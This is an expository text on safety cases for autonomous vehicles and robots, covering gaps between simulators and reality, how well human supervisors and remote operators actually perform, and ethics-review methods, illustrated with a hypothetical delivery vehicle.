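If simulators were accurate, two of them would agree. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested this with PeVi, an industrial system that warns a driver about pedestrians, and two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They built nearly the same plain scene in both: a straight road, one car, and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, looking for close encounters. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. (Nobody should read this as a failure rate of 57% or 59%, because the algorithm was hunting for trouble.)

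Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Of the 229 unsafe PreScan scenarios, only 78 stayed unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the rest, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, and in the other 45 PeVi detected the pedestrian. Agreement was much better in the opposite direction, with 212 of the 236 unsafe Pro-SiVIC scenarios staying unsafe in PreScan. The only diagnosis that both simulators supported was that PeVi does badly when the car travels at 72 km/h or more.

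An engineer with only one of these simulators could have spent weeks on faults that the other would not have shown. Borg and colleagues recommend using several, and *Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives some support for this. In its lane-keeping tests, two simulators combined predicted failures better than either alone. However, those failures were on a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a small car, which is itself a third simulator. Simulators could still agree because they all contain the same mistake.

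### Simulated cars and physical ones

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a 1:16-scale physical car on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three lane-keeping networks under 95 image corruptions of varying kind and strength, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, once in the simulator and once on the track. In 165 of the 285 comparisons (58%) the outcome was equally severe in both. In 76 (27%) it was worse on the real track, and in 44 (15%) it was worse in the simulator.

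The 27% are the worrying ones for a safety case. In a follow-up analysis, the physical car failed in 25 of 86 settings in which the simulated car had completed its lap without a fault. By contrast, 16 of 36 deliberate attacks on the camera image did more harm in the simulator than on the track, and none did less. A simulator can therefore understate one hazard and overstate another, so the company can't correct the error by adding a general safety margin. Some of the difference may have come from the driving networks, because Stocco and colleagues trained one version of each on simulated laps and another on real ones.

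The networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and in reality, yet the cars took different paths. Anyone who compared only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) looked for the source of such differences by replacing the simulation with reality one part at a time. They again used a small car, with two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and a system of separate modules that finds obstacles with a laser sensor. Besides full simulation and fully real runs, they tested two mixtures. In one, the real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, known as mixed reality, they blended simulated objects into real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed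 runs.

| Test | Real run | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The full simulation reproduced none of the real failures and produced five that did not occur on the real track. The samples are small, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the laser system the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track too. Its failures had come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. With simulated sensor data, the laser system failed twice, but comparing failure counts would not have shown that these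 failures differed from the real ones. It hit a different obstacle once and left the lane in a different part of the track once.

### Learned world models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-built simulators with world models, mostly for testing robot arms. The main results look excellent. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between scores in its learned simulator and a real-world leaderboard, across eight policies (the trained networks that control the robots). A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. It used another AI model to judge from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

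But simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be far off. *SimFoundry* (2026), which automatically builds simulated scenes rather than generating video, reports results for three policies on a dish-stacking task. The policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real attempts but only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones, although the correlation was 0.88. A developer could use the simulated scores to reject the worst policy, but a safety case that quoted them as real success rates would be badly wrong.

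Simulators can also either underestimate or overestimate a robot's success. A world model based on Google's video generator Veo underestimated it, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such methods. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality across four tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) found that a comparison model underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the opposite error for weak policies, where older world models generated videos of the robot picking up an object it had actually failed to grasp. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both built more accurate models but measured their accuracy against conventional simulators, so the results don't show how either model compares with a physical robot.

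A world model that predicts success where the real system would fail is especially dangerous in a safety case. It learns from recordings, and recordings of serious accidents are scarce, so its predictions are likely to be least accurate for the events that matter most to safety. The published comparisons can't confirm or rule this out, because they concern robots that fail in a large share of attempts, and a few hundred trials reveal almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000.

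### Arguing that a simulator is good enough

Nobody can show that a simulator is valid in general. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners at several companies said the realism they need depends on the purpose. For example, the simulated small car braked to a stop in a distance about 12% shorter than the real one. The same proportional error in the delivery vehicle's braking would raise its total stopping distance from 9.1 to 9.8 metres. It would still stop for a person ten metres away but not for one at 9.5 metres, so the simulator would be accurate enough to support the first claim but not the second.

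A safety case therefore needs a claim about the simulator as well as one about the vehicle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that developers state what each simulation is for and justify their confidence in the modelled behaviour and the simulator's software. Developers also have to justify any change they make to the system so that it will run in the simulator. Such changes are common. In the pedestrian-warning experiment, PeVi ran too slowly to receive about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so Borg and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

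To make this argument for the delivery vehicle, the company might first name the quantities that decide whether it hits a pedestrian, such as braking distance, delay, and how far away the cameras detect a child. It would then stage a sample of its scenarios on a track with a dummy, including some in which the vehicle only just stops, and compare the outcomes with the simulator's. These runs must be separate from the ones used to tune the simulator, or the agreement proves little. Finally, the company would state the conditions the comparison covered and justify relying on the simulator outside them, as UN testing guidelines recommend.

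In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that developers separately count tests that pass in simulation but fail in reality and tests that do the reverse. The first kind hides danger and the second wastes engineers' time, a difference that a single accuracy figure obscures. They also warn against treating realistic images as the goal, because a more realistic image may not change the vehicle's behaviour, while a tiny timing error can change the pass/fail result when the vehicle barely stops in time. Most of the 235 studies they reviewed did not examine such results; 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

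Paired tests can also correct a simulator's results. Suppose the delivery vehicle passes 95% of 10,000 simulated trips. The company repeats 100 of those trips on a track, and the vehicle passes 91 of them, compared with 96 in simulation. Subtracting the five-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 90%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the 100 real trips alone only if the vehicle tends to fail on the same trips in simulation and on the track. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method of this kind, SureSim, which calculates a range for the real success rate. When simulated outcomes predicted real ones poorly, adding more simulations did not narrow the range.

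### What scenario coverage leaves out

Companies like to report what percentage of a scenario catalogue they have covered, but the catalogue includes only situations that somebody thought to describe. The search by Borg and colleagues varied five numbers. Ten values of each would make 100,000 scenarios, and a system could pass all of them without being tested in rain, on a bend or with a second pedestrian. More values would make the coverage finer but add none of these conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out in their review that repeated success provides no evidence about conditions the campaign omitted.

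An operational design domain helps by giving engineers a list of conditions to cover, but it describes them broadly. "Light rain" covers both a damp road and a layer of wet leaves, so an engineer who simulates only the damp road can truthfully record light rain as tested.

The pass rule can also leave out factors that matter for safety. In PreScan, 396 of the 400 scenarios ended in a collision, because PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes. Borg and colleagues still counted 171 scenarios as safe, because their rule was based on whether PeVi had detected the pedestrian. They point out that a detection may come too late for the driver to react, so a safety case would need a stricter rule.

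### When the simulator copies the proof

A proof and a simulator both need a model of the surroundings. Using the same model for both saves work and lets engineers compare the results directly, but then the simulator can't reveal that the proof's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the following-distance proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the simulated traffic obeys the same limit, no simulated driver will ever break the assumption, so even a million successful runs would add no evidence that real drivers stay within it.

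Those runs would still help find programming mistakes, because the simulator can test anything that the engineers did not copy into it. They might reveal that the control software reads speed in the wrong units, or takes a second to respond where the proof allows half a second.

The delivery company's simulator and proof used the same braking figure in this way. An engineer can easily remedy this by making the simulated road more slippery in small steps until the vehicle starts to hit people ten metres away, which happens when the deceleration falls below about 6 m/s². She then knows how much grip the safety claim depends on, but she can't learn from the simulator how often the streets provide less. Someone has to measure the grip on the streets after rain to find that out.

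## How well people perform as a safety layer

A supervisor watching the delivery vehicle's cameras after rain can see wet leaves on the road even if no engineer thought to include them in the proof or the simulator. That is the best reason to include people in a safety case. But the company also claims that she can stop the vehicle in time when it misjudges a scene.

### Five jobs that people call oversight

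*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual classification of human oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For vehicles and robots, it helps to divide oversight by job, because some jobs give the person much less time than others.

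| Job | Must notice | Must decide | Must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on standby | That the machine is making a mistake or asking for help | Whether to take over | Steer and brake | A few seconds, or less without a warning |
| Remote driver | Everything a driver in the seat would, through cameras | Every manoeuvre | Steer and brake over a network | Fractions of a second, all the time |
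| Remote assistant | What is confusing the machine | Which answer or path to suggest | Send advice | Seconds to minutes, if the machine can wait safely |
| Supervisor of many machines | Which machine is in trouble | Whether to stop it, and which to deal with first | Press stop or send help | Seconds, shared among all the machines |
| Person who authorises an action | Whether the proposed action is right | Yes or no | Approve or refuse | As long as the machine can wait |

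Standby drivers are still common. All of Tesla's Californian robotaxis had one in the second half of 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains that remote driving is harder than it looks because the driver can't feel acceleration, the slope of the road or the resistance of the pedals, and sees everything after a delay. People cope better with a short, steady delay than with one that keeps changing, according to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), but delays on mobile networks often vary.

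### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. People also become complacent with automation, checking a machine less because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. A supervisor monitoring several vehicles on her screens faces the same competing demands on her attention.

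Complacency makes people miss problems that the machine fails to report, while automation bias, a related weakness, makes them follow its wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants got used to automation that worked, then faced its first failure, in which advice was either missing or incorrect. The first failure matters most for a safety case because a supervisor may never face a second one.

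Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of people taking back control of a car. People took over faster in urgent situations, when they were not holding a phone or looking at a screen, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Age made no consistent difference. Studies with longer average takeover times also had more variation in those times.

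That last result is a problem for any safety case that relies on an average takeover time. If nineteen drivers take two seconds and one takes ten, the average is only 2.4 seconds, but the ten-second delay is the one that could kill somebody. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers, warn in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They add that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well they then drove.

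### Judging a machine's decisions

An overseer who approves or corrects a machine's decisions needs to be right when the machine is wrong. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

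Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied widely. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

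These averages don't show whether an overseer improves safety, because they treat all mistakes alike. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. An overseer catches 60 of the errors but also reverses 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 40 + 99 = 139 wrong decisions, more than the machine made alone. But if the 99 mistaken reversals only make a delivery vehicle stop for a minute on a quiet street, most people would accept them in exchange for 60 fewer dangerous errors. The safety case therefore has to count missed errors and mistaken reversals separately.

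How often overseers follow wrong advice depends on who they are. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, then saw AI advice that contradicted it. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time (143 cases), and cadets at the West Point military academy 3.9% of the time (20 cases). The experiment tested only wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cadets would also notice when a machine stays silent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

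*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which AI agents helped a scientist run X-ray experiments in a laboratory. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in three experiments. These rates are low, and they cover only errors that somebody eventually found. Some of the human's catches were still valuable, such as noticing that the measurements had drifted towards one crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human looked at whether the results made physical sense.

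### What experiments leave out

Many participants in laboratory studies have little reason to care how well they perform. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used specialists doing work like their own. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how badly a trained supervisor would do, although Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts is evidence against this.

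For rare emergencies, experiments probably err in the opposite direction and overstate how well people perform. In a one-hour experiment, the experimenter has to stage a failure within the hour, and the participant knows that something is likely to happen. If a delivery vehicle needs rescuing once in 2,000 shifts, a supervisor who works 250 shifts a year would wait eight years, on average, for her first emergency. Nobody has run an experiment with that long a wait. The closest evidence comes from working records, such as that of Uber's safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, who was looking down shortly before her test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

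### A time budget for the delivery vehicle

The delivery company can at least calculate how much time its supervisor needs. The table uses the vehicle's top speed of 30 km/h and assumes a network delay of 0.15 seconds each way, the median Waymo reports for its American centres. The human times are guesses that the company would have to replace with measurements.

| Step | Supervisor busy with another vehicle | Supervisor already watching this one |
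|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detects that something is wrong | 0.5 s | Not needed |
| Alert sounds | 0.2 s | Not needed |
| Video reaches the supervisor | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| She understands the scene and decides | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| She presses the button | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Command reaches the vehicle | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Brakes begin to act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total before braking | 4.8 s | 2.1 s |
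| Distance covered before braking | 40.0 m | 17.5 m |
| Braking distance on a dry road | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| **Total distance** | **45.0 m** | **22.5 m** |

Neither supervisor can stop the vehicle before it reaches a child who runs out ten metres ahead. Even a supervisor who reacted instantly would fail, because the network and brakes alone take 0.8 seconds and the vehicle would need 11.6 metres to stop.

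In the first column, the alert also depends on the vehicle's own vision software. If that software mistakes the child on a scooter for a parked object, no alert sounds, and only a supervisor who happens to be watching could notice the child.

The company therefore has to narrow its claim to trouble visible from further away, such as a street party blocking the road, or slow the vehicle down. At 10 km/h, a supervisor already watching could stop it within 6.4 metres, so the company might assign one person to each vehicle passing the school and lower the speed there. It should also time how quickly its own staff respond on an ordinary afternoon. Boeing designed the 737 MAX using assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and those assumptions were wrong.

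### What robotaxi companies disclosed

Most robotaxi companies have the vehicle drive, or stop, without help, so that no one has to respond within a time budget. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a late or missing answer from its staff should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would pull over by itself. Waymo replied that its vehicles do not request help to avoid collisions, and that they resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers.

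The table combines the replies with the delays that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected from the companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise only | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
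| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise; a tool to move a stopped car at 2 mph had seen use only in training | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff step in, and only Waymo said how many are on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, with about half of the staff in the Philippines. That is about 43 vehicles per person, but the ratio is rough because not every vehicle is on the road at once and agents may handle only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Two weeks later, at a hearing in San Francisco, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio, according to SFCTA, the county's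 transport authority.

If remote staff only advise, a safety case should give them no credit for preventing sudden crashes, but it should include the harm their advice might cause. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

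### When everyone asks at once

Suppose the delivery company grows to 100 vehicles. Paying one person to watch each would cost about as much as paying drivers, so it has the vehicles stop and ask when they are unsure. Each vehicle asks once every two hours, and an answer takes a minute. That makes 50 requests an hour, or a = 0.83 of one person's time. With c people on duty, the chance that a request has to wait follows from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use:

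P(wait) = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

With three supervisors, W is 0.134, the other terms add up to 2.18, and a request has a 5.8% chance of waiting. The average wait over all requests is under two seconds. In theory, three supervisors are more than enough for 100 vehicles.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. But if a power cut turns off the district's traffic lights, 60 vehicles might stop and request help at the same moment. The three supervisors together answer three requests a minute, so the last vehicles would wait 19 minutes and the average wait would be nine and a half. To start on every request within a minute, the company would need 30 people. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a concentrated spike in requests and a backlog. Stanford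 CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that stalled robotaxis can also block one another, so answering them one by one may not clear the street.

The gap is similar at national scale. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a scenario in which all cars in the United States drive themselves and 19,072 remote drivers handle normal demand. If 147,000 vehicles needed a remote driver at once in an emergency, there would be nearly eight vehicles for each driver.

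Sharing staff between vehicles can still be worthwhile. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates that remote centres need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. It models requests as arriving in large batches because, in the design it studies, a vehicle that needs help sends many simulated versions of its near future to many workers at once. It bases the number of staff on the probability that demand exceeds capacity, which average workload predicts poorly. The method still needs a realistic estimate of how large the batches get. Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper than staffing for them. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its vehicles information about outages so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

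### Blame without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argued that such rules can do harm because they make faulty systems look acceptable and let the systems' makers and buyers shift responsibility to the human overseers. Green wanted institutions to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

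He was writing about government decisions about people, but his criticism also fits the delivery company well. Its manual makes the supervisor responsible for stopping the vehicle, though the time budget shows that she often can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test of whether a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. When a child is ten metres ahead, the supervisor fails the second part of that test because she can't influence the vehicle in time, however hard she concentrates, so blaming her wouldn't protect anyone.

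Defenders of oversight reply that companies can design the job better. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster to alerts they can hear or feel. Companies can also limit workload and fatigue, though they disagree about how. May Mobility's reply to Markey describes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work twelve-hour shifts with breaks. Neither company gave evidence of how its schedule affects errors.

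Training can include deliberate faults. Airport security staff already see fictitious weapons in X-ray images of real bags, and a delivery company could similarly insert a recorded near miss into a supervisor's video feed. May Mobility turns sessions that its staff handled badly into training simulations. However, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

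Planted faults can also be used to measure how many faults a supervisor catches, which answers Green more directly. If she catches 59 out of 59, the company can claim with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of such faults, by the same reasoning used for crash-free miles. The claim covers only the kinds of fault that the company planted. It may also overstate how many she would catch in normal work, because frequent tests keep her more alert than years of uneventful driving would. Even so, the result would be far better evidence than a training certificate. Waymo measures whether its assistants answer correctly and how long they take, but those measurements don't cover problems for which no vehicle asked for help.

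Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes, so a company could formally comply while providing the kind of oversight that Green criticised.

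These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex. Road vehicles come under section B, so Article 14 does not bind their makers directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

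## What ethics review adds to a safety case

A supervisor can stop a delivery vehicle when it misjudges a scene, but her job doesn't include deciding whether it should drive past a primary school. The company saves on drivers' wages and its customers get cheap deliveries, while children who aren't customers bear part of the risk. Engineers can measure that risk, but ethics reviewers still need to consider whether it is fair to impose it on the children.

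People use the word "ethics" for three activities around autonomous systems. In an ethics review, a panel examines a project and approves it, refuses it or sets conditions. In ethics by design, developers turn ethical requirements into design requirements while they can still change the system. Some engineers also build ethical rules into the machine, so that a care robot, for example, checks whether a person agrees before it calls for help. A company can do any one of these without the others, and a robot could follow its ethical rules perfectly but still have a purpose that a panel would refuse.

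### How ethics changes the argument

Ethics review can widen what counts as harm. The delivery vehicle's cameras film children arriving at school every morning. A conventional hazard analysis would leave this out because filming can't injure anyone, but an ethical hazard analysis should include the loss of privacy. The company might then require the vehicle to delete images of faces within an hour, and engineers can verify that requirement like any other.

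A panel can also refuse a use that meets every technical target. Suppose the vehicle fails to notice one pedestrian in 1,000, which is within the company's limit. Wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, and the vehicle misses one in 20 of them but only about one in 2,000 of everyone else. It is therefore about 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as another pedestrian. A panel could reasonably refuse to let one group bear so much of the risk, a concern that also appears in a draft British safety principle for self-driving vehicles.

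### Looking for ethical hazards

BS 8611, a British standard for robots, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethics. Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain the method in *RoboTed*, using the standard's 2016 edition. That edition defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment, and an ethical hazard as a possible source of such harm. It lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Designers identify which hazards apply to their robot, judge how serious each risk is, and choose a way to reduce it. The standard also suggests how to check that the remedy works.

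Winfield and Winkle applied the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner's face, and lets parents watch and listen through it. A child might play with it obsessively, so they suggested that the bear should sometimes "need to sleep". She might also confide in it without realising that her parents were listening, so they suggested that it should speak in the parents' own voices whenever they are connected. The parents might come to rely on the bear to mind the child. Winfield and Winkle thought this risk so serious that they recommended removing the child-minding function, even though it might work exactly as intended. Because the bear was imaginary, no manufacturer had to give up a real product to follow this recommendation.

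They describe the process as subjective, and no agreed measure exists for a hazard such as trusting a robot too much. They also found hazards missing from the standard's list, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), revised several parts to help users identify ethical risks. Luckcuck argues that every hazard assessment should cover ethical hazards, because leaving people to discover them in use is unethical.

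Guide words can help a group find ethical hazards that a standard list omits. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a safety engineering method in which participants take a function of the robot and ask what would happen if users got "more" of it than they expected, got it "late", or got the "opposite". The trial used a robot that offers to set up a video call when it infers that its user is lonely. Participants identified seven hazards from the word "more" alone. One of them, which BS 8611 did not list, was that the user might begin to doubt her own feelings because the robot kept treating her as lonely. The five participants were the paper's authors, so the trial provides little evidence of what the robot's users would worry about.

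### From values to requirements

The IEEE 7000 standard is meant for the earliest stage of a project. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes its procedure. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

1. The developers and a broad range of affected people answer three questions. What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it? How would it change people's character in the long run? Which of the team's own principles would it affect that they want to preserve?
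2. The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and adds anything that the law or philosophical literature includes but the participants missed.
3. Executives and representatives of the affected people rank the values. The criteria include legal and ethical obligations, so a popular feature can't simply push privacy aside.
4. The team turns each value into requirements, where possible with a threshold that engineers can test.
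5. For each requirement, the team lists what might prevent the system from meeting it and adds a control against each threat.
6. A "value register" records the whole chain, and the team updates it if the system has unexpected effects in use.

A blind resident might say that she can't hear the delivery vehicle coming. The company could then require the vehicle to be audible to a person with normal hearing from ten metres away in ordinary traffic noise. A passing lorry might drown it out, so the vehicle would need to get louder as the street gets louder. Engineers can test all of this, but they would probably not have thought of it if every pedestrian in their simulator could see.

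Asking people about their concerns can give different answers from reading a list of principles. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who studied a system for tracking customers in a clothes shop. Students who had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical problem. Others went to the shop without reading the list and talked to elderly customers, who cared more about getting help quickly.

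In three case studies, each participant named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the product might violate a value and 63 values it might promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) likewise found that the ethical questions led people to name more values, and more original ones, for a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. These results measure what participants thought of, and a longer list may just contain more minor problems. In one telemedicine case study, the company had already settled its business purpose and its managers were reluctant to change it, so even a good list had limited influence.

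### An ethics argument for a robotaxi

Lists of hazards and values don't show whether the system as a whole is acceptable. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides a template, called PRAISE, for arguing that it is. The template is written in Goal Structuring Notation, and its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose and in a stated context will be ethically acceptable. The paper defines ethically acceptable use as use that no affected group could reasonably reject. An objection is reasonable only if a person could justify it to others who have interests of their own.

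Four principles underpin the claim, with transparency in a supporting role. Porter and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within a five-mile-wide area.

| Principle | What the developer must argue | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The system really benefits particular groups | Passengers travel more easily and residents breathe cleaner air |
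| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | The cameras don't invade pedestrians' privacy |
| Respect for human autonomy | It doesn't unduly limit people's control | A passenger alone at night doesn't have to share with a drunken stag party |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Taxi drivers who lose their work get retraining or other compensation |
| Transparency | People have the information to check the other claims | Investigators can find out why developers chose certain training data |

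The developer records the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group in three tables, then compares them. No group should bear risk without benefit, receive only a small benefit without compensation, or lose too much control. If changes to the car, the service or the streets can't prevent these outcomes, Porter and colleagues conclude that deployment would be unacceptable. The developer also checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities, for instance by making poorer residents travel further to find affordable transport. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups negotiate changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. They might agree that the council will publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if the air gets worse.

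By this test, the delivery company has a problem because the schoolchildren bear a risk and receive nothing in return. It might keep its vehicles off the street at the start and end of the school day, or pay for a safer crossing. The result still depends on the engineers' figures. If the braking test is wrong for wet leaves, the table understates the children's risk, and people may accept a compromise they would have rejected had they known the true figure.

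### Making one rule checkable

Some ethical requirements are precise enough for a computer to check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for writing such requirements, known as SLEEC rules after the five kinds of norm. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

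The starting principle is respect for the person's autonomy. A robot can't observe autonomy, so the rule uses a stand-in that it can observe, whether the person agrees to a call for help. The robot therefore needs to recognise spoken agreement. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. A separate rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

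These rules can conflict. If the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, the robot must not call before 12:04, but if the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, it must call by 12:03. A tool called SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a mathematical model and comparing them in pairs. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set together and can detect rules that prevent the robot from doing its job. It found that the robot would never call for an unconscious person during the four minutes, because she can't agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to cover only people who respond, so the robot also needs a way to check for a response, such as asking "Are you okay?"

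Shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one resolved the conflict over the fire, but the rule now respects a conscious person's refusal for only one minute, even when nothing is burning. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the four-minute ban would also have resolved the conflict. Both versions are consistent, and no tool can determine which one treats the person better.

Engineers can then verify a design against the rules. In one design, the robot was slow to abandon its current task when someone fell. The checker produced a counterexample in which the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal and called for help five minutes after the fall, one minute too late.

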